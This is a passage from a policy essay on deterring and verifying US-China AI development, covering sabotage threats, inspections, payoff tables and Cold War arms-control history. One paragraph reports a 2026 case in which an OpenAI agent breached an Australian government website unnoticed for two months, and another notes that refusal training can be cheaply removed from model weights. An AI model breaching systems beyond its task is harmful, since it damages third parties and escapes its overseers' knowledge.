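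Sanctions could therefore probably replace sabotage as a way to enforce moderate limits while AGI seemed years away. But if a state were on the verge of AGI, sanctions would be a poor substitute for being able to stop its project. An agreement could make this possible without a covert attack, by letting inspectors shut down a site or by providing for the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. States that agreed to this would turn the threat of sabotage into enforcement that both had accepted.

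### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

A state cannot deter or enforce unless it knows what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes two possible mistakes. American intelligence might miss a powerful new model architecture and leave China to reach superintelligence unopposed. Or it might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was surging ahead, and begin sabotage.

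Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are visible but can be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model, R1, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors and owed its success partly to better algorithms.
- Progress can come in bursts that are over before intelligence agencies understand them.
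- Many laboratories, some with several sites, would need watching at once.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the work behind it.

He adds that each government might spread false information to make its projects look less advanced than they are. These problems can make waiting seem dangerous. A government that fears an undetected breakthrough may attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, may attack first.

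Even good spying can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting an intelligence recursion in a given year, and spies would notice a real one 80% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would be real. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1%, about 81% would be real. A government could then respond to an alarm with more confidence, and an innocent rival would have less reason to fear a mistaken response.

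Inspections would help most in showing what a known site is for, and inspectors who arrive with permission would be less likely than spies to cause a crisis. Inspections would not solve every problem on Arnold's list. For example, counting chips reveals no more about a new algorithm than satellite images do.

### What verification can do so far

The methods states would need to verify compliance are at very different stages of development. Counting equipment in a building that its owner has declared requires access more than new technology. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, is already sold commercially. But it normally protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine, and a hostile government would want much stronger evidence that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Sytsma and Moon recommend investing in such methods so that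 a state can show compliance without exposing its secrets.

Other methods are proposals or early research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on implementing these ideas as early but promising. Patell and Guest discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms that would be built into AI hardware to restrict what it can do. They cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

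| What a state wants to confirm | Possible method | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| A declared site contains the reported chips | Visits by inspectors and checks on chip location | Visits are possible now with access, and remote checks are at an early stage |
| A training run stayed within agreed limits | Records or proofs from trusted hardware | Some components exist, but rivals would need stronger protection against tampering |
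| Chips cannot serve forbidden uses | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed, and perhaps several years away |
| A known model lacks a dangerous ability or will refuse to use it | Tests that protect the developer's secrets | Relatively immature |
| No secret project exists | Tracking of chips throughout a country | Proposed, and likely to be intrusive |

The items in the last two rows are the hardest to verify. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo this training. An inspector would therefore have to confirm that nobody had altered the model after the test. To rule out a secret project, a government would have to show that it had accounted for every large group of chips.

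Craig Martin and Michael Kelly sound more confident than Patell and Guest. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they claim that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The two views are compatible if an agreement covers declared activities at large sites, but harder to reconcile if it has to rule out every hidden site.

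Verification also depends on what a government knows about its own companies. Sytsma and Moon argue that a state cannot prove compliance to a rival if it cannot see what its own AI industry is doing. For this reason, they regard registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports as part of a country's security. The 2026 breach of an Australian government website supports their argument. OpenAI took about two months to learn what its own agent had done, so a government that relied on the company for information could not have reported the breach sooner.

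Verification is therefore unlikely to replace espionage soon, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to supplement spying and sabotage. Inspectors could take over much of the work at declared sites, while intelligence agencies would still have to look for undeclared ones. This would still help, because spies could concentrate on fewer places. But a potential attacker would also learn a lot about the inspected sites.

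### Making compliance safe

The strategist Thomas Schelling emphasised that threats depend on assurance. Drawing on his work, Patell and Guest divide deterrence into a credible threat against a rival that defects and credible restraint towards one that cooperates.

An earlier example shows how much the second part matters. Winning was worth 100, an attempt cost 10 and slower development was worth 20, so a 70% chance of sabotage was enough to deter an attempt. If saboteurs also attack a compliant state's slower project half the time, holding back is worth only 10 on average, and the required chance rises to 80%. If they always attack it, holding back is worth nothing, and the required chance is 90%.

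States that comply would also face Fearon's commitment problem, because a rival that obtained AGI anyway could break its promises to them. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI gave it the means.

They see two basic difficulties. AI could change the balance of power so much that penalties that restrain a government today would no longer matter to it. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. A sincere promise might therefore not reassure anyone for long.

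In the model, a rival first decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, each state loses *c*. If it does not, the United States obtains a decisive strategic advantage, and an aggressive American government would gain *V* from exploiting it. If the government would lose *m* by breaking a public promise, the promise restrains it only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. The damage to its reputation is unlikely to match the value of world domination.

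Spending money in advance to demonstrate good intentions works no better. An aggressive government would also pay to look peaceful, because avoiding a preventive war would let it dominate its rivals later. It would gain more from being seen as peaceful than a government that really was peaceful.

Assurance is more likely to prevent war if the rival is uncertain whether it would be dominated. Suppose the rival would lose *L* if dominated and *c* if it went to war, and it thinks the chance of domination is *x*. War makes sense for it only if *xL* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 60, it will not attack unless it thinks domination is more than 60% likely. Assurance that lowers its estimate from 70% to 50% could therefore prevent a war, even if the rival remained deeply suspicious. Patell and Guest similarly argue that modest measures could keep a rival's fear below the level at which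 it would attack, because it may doubt that domination is technically possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would want it.

Some of these measures are ordinary political steps. The United States could appoint leaders with a record of restraint, strengthen Congress's control over first strikes and covert action, or hold regular talks about how it intends to use AI. It could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably not be enough, but several together might reassure a rival.

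Their more speculative proposals would make exploitation costly or impossible:

- An escrow arrangement would keep many American AI chips in a country over which Washington had little control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.
- Active shields would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody could deceive the weapons about whether an attack had happened.
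- Automatic degradation would disable important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. A government with powerful AI might also recover its escrowed chips by force, or build new weapons without the agreed constraints.

A country's vulnerability to sabotage can give its rival some assurance. If China could disable an American project, it would not have to trust American promises completely, and an agreement would be less risky. Deterrence could therefore support cooperation even if neither side used the threat to make demands. The escrowed chips work on the same principle but are less dangerous, because the United States would offer them voluntarily and both sides would know in advance what the United States stood to lose.

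Measures meant to reassure a rival can alarm it instead. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans expected this to calm Beijing, but the Chinese participants thought the carrier was now harder to attack and ideally placed to start combat operations. If the United States moved chips or weapons to keep them safe from an accident, it could cause similar alarm unless the two governments had discussed the move beforehand.

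### Checking the payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four payoff tables to argue that states need not race. They start with the view of those who favour racing and then change one outcome at a time. The next table gives the payoff to one of two identical states at each stage. The last column, which they do not calculate, gives the probability the state must assign to its rival holding back before it does better by holding back too.

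| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races | Required chance that the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Winning is less valuable | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Deterrence and cooperation are available | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above one-third |

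The first stage is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The last stage is the stag hunt described earlier.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at the third stage. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, both choices yield 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A state with the slightest doubt about its rival should therefore still race. The authors' arguments about the dangers of racing and the limited value of winning remove most of the temptation to race, but holding back becomes the better choice only with the change at the last stage.

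That change raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They justify the increase by saying that deterrence and cooperation both limit the risks of AI and that cooperation may also reduce the risk of war. Since they add the two benefits together, the table cannot show how much each contributes, and cooperation might account for the whole increase. Testing whether the two are complements would require separate payoffs for a world with neither, with each alone, and with both.

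It is also odd to represent deterrence as a reward for restraint, since threats work mainly by making racing less attractive. Starting from the third stage, suppose sabotage reduces the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 3 − *d*. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back pays 3*p* and racing pays (3 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is then better when

*p* > 1/(1 + *d*)

If sabotage lowers a lone racer's payoff by 1, restraint is reasonable only if the state thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. If it lowers the payoff by 2, the threshold is one-third, the same as at the fourth stage. If it lowers the payoff by 3, so that racing alone gains nothing, the threshold is 25%. The threat of sabotage makes restraint reasonable for a state that has some trust in its rival, but it does not remove the danger of being the only one to hold back.

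Sabotage might reduce that danger too. A state that isn't racing could disable its rival's project to avoid domination. Suppose this raises its payoff from 0 to 1, the same as in a mutual race. That alone would make racing and holding back equally good. But if sabotage also lowers a lone racer's payoff even slightly, holding back is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will do the same. The ability to protect oneself could therefore matter more than the size of the penalty. But this protection is also the more doubtful of the two effects, because a state that has fallen behind would have to find and disable the leading project in time.

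The leading country may have some protection without sabotage. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less new work to learn from and would probably slow down too. An American government that held back alone might then get a higher payoff than the tables show. If that payoff were 0.5 instead of 0, a sabotage penalty of 1 would make restraint better at any chance above one-third, instead of one-half. The argument applies only to the leader, and it weakens once the follower can make its own breakthroughs.

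Invented numbers can illustrate the missing comparison. Starting again from the third stage, suppose that cooperation alone raises the payoff for mutual restraint by 2 and that sabotage alone reduces the payoff for racing by 2. Either measure lowers the required chance that the rival will hold back to one-third, and both together lower it to one-fifth. A state that puts this chance at 25% would race under either measure alone but hold back under both, so for this state they are complements. A state that puts it at 40% would hold back under either one alone, so adding the other wouldn't change its decision. Combining them is therefore most useful between rivals with little trust in each other, as long as the threats don't destroy the trust they have.

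### What other models suggest

Other recent models differ on how much support restraint needs. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether restraint is rational depends on how much governments fear losing control of AI. Their formulas imply that, when two states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is low, each would rather match a rival's pause than race once it considers a loss of control about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It would pause while its rival raced only if that ratio were above about 8.9.

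A threat or an agreement could change the outcome in the middle range between those values. Roussel and colleagues include neither in their model, but their formulas allow for a smaller winner's advantage, which is one possible effect of sabotage. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe victory, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Governments less afraid of catastrophe would then be willing to match a pause.

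Repeated dealings between states don't necessarily help them cooperate. Sytsma and Moon find that states can sustain restraint if they can detect cheating and still have time to punish it. But in Root's model, repetition makes the competition worse, as do the prospect of new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Root also finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Sytsma and Moon agree that fear of a shared catastrophe discourages some cheating, but they think only detection can deter a state that aims to reach AGI first. For the period when AGI is close, they recommend agreements that tie a state's position after AGI to its behavior beforehand. They want governments to negotiate these agreements early, while the threat of punishment can still support them.

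A close race may make a truce both more valuable and harder to keep. An essay in Lawfare argues that cooperation makes more sense the closer a military technology race is, because the rivals can then obtain the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. Roussel and colleagues find that two states are also most likely to race each other when they are nearly equal. Both could be right, because nearly equal rivals have a balance worth preserving, but each can hope to upset it with a small advantage. A commentary in Fortune (2026) treats the competition as a stag hunt, in which part of the benefit of cooperating is avoiding mistakes such as overestimating a threat. Inspections would reduce those mistakes, and a way to stop cheating would be most valuable when a small lead could decide the outcome.

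## How deterrence and cooperation can undermine each other

If a government can sabotage its rival's AI projects, the rival may be less willing to admit inspectors. Signing an agreement may also make it harder for a government to carry out sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention only the harm to cooperation, warning that deterrence could create enough hostility to undermine most of it. Hostility is one of several ways deterrence could undermine cooperation, and how serious each is depends partly on the kind of threat a state makes.

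### Whether threats restrain or provoke

A government that arms itself for protection usually makes its neighbours less secure, because they can't be sure how it will use its weapons. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that it is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive AI projects are hard to tell apart, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its owner is training. Experts disagree about whether AI will give attackers the advantage. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that it could, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, whereas Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear arsenals.

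In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts grow. In the deterrence model, an aggressor advances when it thinks its opponents are weak or lack resolve, so firmness restrains it and concessions encourage it. In the spiral model, both states want only security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with more precautions of its own, so firmness escalates the conflict. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) adds that such a spiral can damage political relations as well as intensify competition.

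A government that doesn't know whether its rival is ambitious or frightened has to weigh the risk of failing to deter an ambitious state against the risk of provoking a frightened one. Suppose that an ambitious state would race 80% of the time if left alone and 40% of the time under threat, while a frightened state would race 10% of the time if left alone and 40% of the time under threat. If there is a 30% chance that the rival is ambitious, threats raise the overall chance of a race from 31% to 40%. They reduce it only if the chance that the rival is ambitious is above about 43%. Now suppose that the threats come with assurance, so that a frightened state under threat races only 20% of the time. With the same 30% chance of an ambitious rival, the overall chance of a race is then 26%, and threats reduce the chance of a race whenever the chance of an ambitious rival is above 20%.

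MAIM is supposed to threaten only states that bid for dominance, but it may also alarm governments with no such plans if they discover preparations for sabotage and can't verify what would trigger it. If Chinese engineers found American code hidden in a data centre's cooling system, they couldn't tell whether Washington meant to use it only against an intelligence recursion or also on the first day of a war over Taiwan.

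Any threat creates some risk of a spiral, because the state making it must be able to carry it out. Covert sabotage increases the risk because it requires hostile access in peacetime and leaves the victim to guess its purpose. A redline that a state draws only for its rivals is also more provocative than one that binds both sides. States could reduce the risk by declaring the same limits for themselves as for their rivals and by keeping their means of sabotage away from power grids, hospitals and military command systems.

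### Whether China is racing

The United States needs to know whether ambition or fear drives China's government, and an observation helps only if the two motives would lead to different behaviour. An ambitious government and a frightened one would both build large data centres. Both might also refuse to slow down, one because it wanted to win and the other because it feared being left behind. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) quotes Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who says that China's government has rejected a slowdown as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Either ambition or fear could explain that rejection.

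China's leading developers give away much of their work, which is more revealing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that many frontier models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They add that governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries. A state set on dominance would probably spend more and share less. They also cite a 2025 paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for the idea of a Chinese race to AGI in public rhetoric, investment or the concentration of resources. His Wire China article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrasts China's focus on long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

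Rendall and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They do not yet see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also endorse Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people and organisations associated with the United States created nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies have an interest in promoting it because fear of China is an argument against regulating them. That interest is a reason to want other evidence, though it doesn't make the story false.

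These sources are not independent, because Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. Open models also have a commercial explanation, since a company that trails its competitors can win users by giving its product away. Rendall and colleagues cite, as a contrast, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public evidence favours the view that China was not racing, but it can't rule out a secret project and might not reflect a recent change of policy.

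Chinese analysts have a similar problem in judging the United States. CBS News reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing AI rules into law would cause the United States to lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. A Chinese official who took such remarks literally might conclude that only firmness would restrain Washington. President Xi has warned of a loss of control over AI and called for international cooperation, but an American official could just as easily dismiss this, because even an ambitious government loses little by saying it.

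Threats of sabotage would make such judgments harder because a state that isn't racing might also hide its projects to protect them. This would weaken some of the best evidence on whether deterrence is needed. Suppose American analysts think China is as likely to be racing as not. They expect a racing state to hide its largest projects 60% of the time and any other state to do so 10% of the time. If they discover hidden projects, they should raise their estimate that China is racing to about 86%. But if fear of sabotage leads a state that isn't racing to hide its projects 50% of the time, the same discovery should raise the estimate only to about 55%.

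### Secrecy as a cost to research

A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its projects. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, predicts extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage. A government might also restrict foreign travel by its scientists, classify their results and keep foreigners out of its laboratories. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make joint safety research much harder. The threat of sabotage could have the same effect, even though it is meant to prevent a race.

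If governments sabotaged AI projects through software, sharing software would be one of the first forms of cooperation to suffer. Suppose a foreign testing tool would save a laboratory 100 days of work a year, but a hidden backdoor in it would cause the laboratory to lose 5,000 days. If the chance of a backdoor is 1%, the expected loss is 50 days and the laboratory should use the tool. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is 150 days and it should build its own. Sabotage could therefore discourage a rival from using harmless safety tools too.

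If deterrence ends cooperation, the harm to safety research can outweigh the benefit of the extra time. In an earlier example, cooperation raised progress from 1 unit a year to 1.5, or 4.5 units in three years. Without cooperation, the same progress would take four and a half years, so deterrence would have to add at least a year and a half to make up for the loss. The earlier estimates of the time gained ranged from about eight months to three years, depending on how fast algorithms improve. The loss of cooperation would cancel the benefit at the lower end of that range but not at the upper end. If secrecy also slowed each country's own safety research by a quarter, even three extra years would only make up for the lost progress.

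Much safety work could survive, because a state would still have a selfish interest in helping its rivals keep control of their AI. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, recommends what CBS News calls "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each reduce the risks for their own security, whatever the other does. This would protect research that is useful once published, but it would do less for joint experiments or for incident reports that reveal how a laboratory works.

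Any threat to destroy projects gives their owners a reason to hide and harden them, but distrust of shared code comes mainly from covert sabotage. A declared threat to cut off a rival's chip supplies wouldn't make the rival more suspicious of a shared testing tool. States that insist on keeping the option of sabotage could at least promise never to use safety software, research visits or emergency channels for it. The promise would be hard to verify, but a state that broke it would risk losing access to all three if its rival found out.

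### What an inspection gives away

Inspections are meant to counteract secrecy, but they can expose the inspected country to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this conflict is the main obstacle to limiting arms. An agreement has to let the inspecting state learn enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it would rather use the information against the other state than keep the agreement.

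Their model makes the first requirement precise. In each period, a state that arms in secret pays a cost *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Let *R* be the benefit the agreement creates, *G* the advantage of having armed over being caught, and δ the weight the state gives to the next period. The agreement can deter secret arming only if

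δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*R* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. A greater temptation requires a higher τ, which usually means more intrusive inspections. The second requirement sets an upper limit on τ, because intrusive inspections also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. If the lowest τ that deters cheating is above that limit, no agreement is possible.

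An example with invented figures shows how this might work for AI. Suppose the owner of a data centre gains 20 by keeping an agreement and 100 by cheating undetected, but loses 50 if caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 53%. The inspecting state gains 10 from the agreement. It would lose 60 by attacking, whether or not the attack succeeded, and gain 100 if the attack disabled the site, so it will attack only if the chance of success is above 70%. The table compares three arrangements, also with invented figures.

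| Arrangement | Chance of detecting cheating | Chance that an attack would succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 35% | The owner cheats |
| Chip counts and sensors at agreed points | 60% | 45% | The agreement holds |
| Full access to the building, network and staff | 95% | 80% | The inspecting state attacks |

The middle arrangement works only while the cost of an attack stays high. Suppose the inspecting state trains a force of saboteurs, which lowers that cost to 30. It will now attack if the chance of success is above 40%, so even the limited inspection is too dangerous for the owner. But without inspectors, the owner will cheat. Preparing for sabotage has made a workable agreement impossible, although neither state's aims have changed.

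Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in three historical settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq after the Gulf War, the office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting the programmes meant learning about his security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspections of the most sensitive sites even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials mistook this for evidence that it was hiding weapons.

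The conflict between transparency and security is milder when the restricted activity is large, slow and easy to distinguish from civilian work. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors because spies could see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Big AI data centres resemble battleships in size, but the work inside them is more like aircraft manufacture because it can serve civilian or military purposes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of such technology.

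The risk of inspections also depends on who owns the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in a country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, because inspectors have less to reveal. By this reasoning, American AI companies would be safer to inspect for now. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government, so China may fear that inspections would expose more. The difference would shrink if the US government turned frontier AI into a military project.

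Any threat to disable a project, whether covert or declared, creates this problem, because inspectors may learn how to carry out the threat. Threats of sanctions create it much less, since knowing a building's layout doesn't help anyone restrict a country's trade. Inspections that expose a project's weaknesses give its owner a reason to keep inspectors out, although MAIM's supporters might welcome the exposure because they want projects to remain vulnerable.

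### How far private verification would help

In principle, better technology could let inspectors detect cheating without learning anything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe reducing what verification reveals as a central research challenge. In the example above, suppose the gain from undetected cheating rises to 400 because AGI is near. The owner will then comply only if the chance of detection is at least 84%. Limited inspections detect too little to reach that threshold, and full access is too dangerous. A privacy-preserving method that raised detection to 90% and left the attack's chance of success at 45% would make the agreement workable again, provided the cost of an attack was still 60.

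The United States and the Soviet Union used a simpler version of this idea in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections but eventually decided it couldn't accept them itself. It then developed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, because they concluded that their military opposed them more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength.

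A sensor for AI would have a harder task, because a missile has a physical size and shape, while a forbidden training run may differ from a permitted one only in its software. Even a perfect method would confirm that a particular site was important. If the saboteurs from the previous example remained, so that an attack cost only 30, the private method would also have to keep the chance of a successful attack at or below 40%. Satellites and spies already give an attacker a 35% chance, so the method could reveal almost nothing more that would help.

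Private verification could protect model weights, algorithms and trade secrets better than the site itself. This would still be a large improvement, because satellites can already locate a big data centre, but only someone with inside access would know how to corrupt its work.

A neutral inspectorate could also help by reporting only whether a country had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the conflict in principle, but both states would have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and competent. After what happened in Iraq, a suspicious government would want proof that they weren't working for its rival.

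### Shared knowledge that protects a rival

Cooperation can in turn make sabotage less effective. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it might help a rival reach a redline sooner. If both states benefit equally, neither falls behind, but both have less time to detect and respond to a dangerous project. Only some kinds of research create this problem, so states can reduce it by cooperating on safer subjects such as verification.

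Cooperation on security weakens the threat of sabotage more directly. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that sharing good cybersecurity practice was one of the easier things the two countries could do. Better security would protect each country's models from criminals and terrorists, but also from the other country's government. In an earlier example, a state would hold back only if sabotage was at least 70% likely to succeed. If shared defences cut that likelihood from 80% to 60%, the threat would no longer deter the state.

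The remaining threats would be the most violent ones, because better software security doesn't stop missiles. Governments could limit this effect by sharing defences for hospitals, banks and power grids before those for frontier training clusters, but that might make it easier for criminals to steal a frontier model. A more complete solution would be to secure the clusters against everyone and replace covert access with an agreed way to shut them down.

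### Agreements that forbid intrusions

An agreement may also ban the intrusions that sabotage depends on. Mazarr proposes doing this deliberately, by having the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. How much is lost depends on whether the ban covers spying as well as sabotage. Arnold notes that the Cold War superpowers tacitly allowed each other some espionage, but considers it an open question whether states would tolerate it in AI.

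A ban on all intrusion would leave each state more dependent on inspectors, who see only declared sites. A narrower agreement could allow observation from outside and forbid anything that entered or altered a rival's systems. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellite surveillance made the first major limits on strategic nuclear arms possible because each superpower could check compliance without the other's help. But satellites reveal less about AI. Access that lets a spy read a training log may also let him corrupt the training run, so states would find it hard to permit this kind of spying and reliably prevent sabotage.

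A state that respected a ban might also lose its ability to respond if the agreement failed. Suppose its chance of sabotaging a cheater falls from 70% to 40% as its hackers lose access to foreign networks. In the repeated game described earlier, a demanding agreement needed a 30% chance of successful sabotage when AGI was 20% likely to arrive within the year, and a 60% chance when AGI was 50% likely. A 40% chance would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

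The parties could agree that the ban lapses if one of them refuses an inspection or commits a proven violation. The legal right to intrude would return at once, but hackers might need months to regain access. Joint off-switches would avoid this delay without giving either side a reason to break into the other's networks in peacetime.

### Reluctance to respond

Governments may hesitate to punish cheating because they want to save the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, claims that the United States is usually reluctant to expose or act on violations, and often continues to honour an agreement's terms and spirit long after its opponents have stopped.

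If this is true, good verification is not enough to ensure compliance. In the data centre example, the owner complied if the chance of being caught and punished was at least 53%, and limited inspections detected 60% of violations. The agreement therefore holds only if the inspecting state punishes about nine in ten of the violations it detects. If it overlooks a fifth of them, the owner does better by cheating.

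A state may respond slowly to a violation for reasons other than misplaced trust. The evidence may be ambiguous, and a public accusation can reveal how an intelligence agency obtained it. Coe and Vaynman also mention research suggesting that exposing one country's cheating can weaken other countries' incentive to comply. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would carry out threats of sabotage even if they had no treaty to protect. An agreement could make a response easier by defining the violation beforehand and giving the injured state a recognised right to act.

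How much leaders' reluctance to punish violations matters depends on the design of the agreement. If punishing each violation requires a new political decision, leaders can always find a reason to wait. Waiting would be harder if modest penalties, such as a halt to chip deliveries, took effect automatically, like the snapback of sanctions on Iran. Sabotage and military force are poorly suited to automatic use, because a false alarm could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

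## What past and present rivalries show

Nobody has reported a case of one state disabling another's frontier AI project, so evidence on how threats affect cooperation has to come from other rivalries. The most useful cases are those where a state threatened or attacked something its rival valued while the two were negotiating, or might have been. The main questions in each case are how long the threat or attack delayed the rival and whether the two sides cooperated more or less afterwards.

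### From the Cuban missile crisis to arms control

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and threatened further action, and within two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy had combined the threat with assurances, promising publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

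The threat got the missiles out of Cuba but did not slow the Soviet missile programme. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 ten years later. Some historians attribute this build-up to the humiliation in Cuba, often citing the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov, who warned an American negotiator that his country would never let this happen again. Others reply that Moscow had begun developing the new missiles before the crisis and might have built many of them anyway.

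Cooperation grew during the same years. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The U.S. State Department's official history of the hotline agreement says the Cuban missile crisis, when messages took hours to get through, proved the need for a direct link. It also says the two sides had spent years discussing safeguards against accidental war, so the crisis seems to have hastened a step they were already considering.

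The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Washington sent aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an American intervention. A channel for AI incidents could serve the same purpose if one country's AI agent broke into the other's computers.

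Limits on weapons took much longer. In 1967 Johnson proposed restricting defences against missiles, and the Soviet premier refused. In June 1968, days after the Senate voted to keep funding an American missile defence system, Moscow said it was ready to talk. Two months later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not begin until November 1969. They produced two agreements in May 1972. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites.

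The sequence in 1968 suggests that the American defence programme gave Moscow a reason to bargain, as President Nixon later argued. But by then the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in missiles, so it could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority. The historian John Maurer complicates both readings in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022). He argues that some American officials wanted the talks to make the balance more stable, while others wanted to restrain Soviet programmes and protect areas where the United States led. SALT I suited both groups because it froze launchers but let each side put more warheads on each missile. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

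The ABM Treaty is the closest precedent for MAIM's proposal that states leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Each superpower agreed to leave most of its territory open to nuclear attack, so rivals can evidently accept mutual vulnerability. But the defences they gave up in 1972 were expensive and might not have worked, whereas an AI developer would give up security measures that work fairly well and also keep out thieves. The treaty also protected each side's ability to retaliate, while MAIM would protect its ability to strike first.

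Pressure therefore preceded or accompanied each of these agreements, and only the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed one. Cooperation has not lasted as well as deterrence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A November 2026 paper from Perry World House attributes this to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal, and finds that nuclear-armed states are now investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

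### Osirak and Iraq's secret programme

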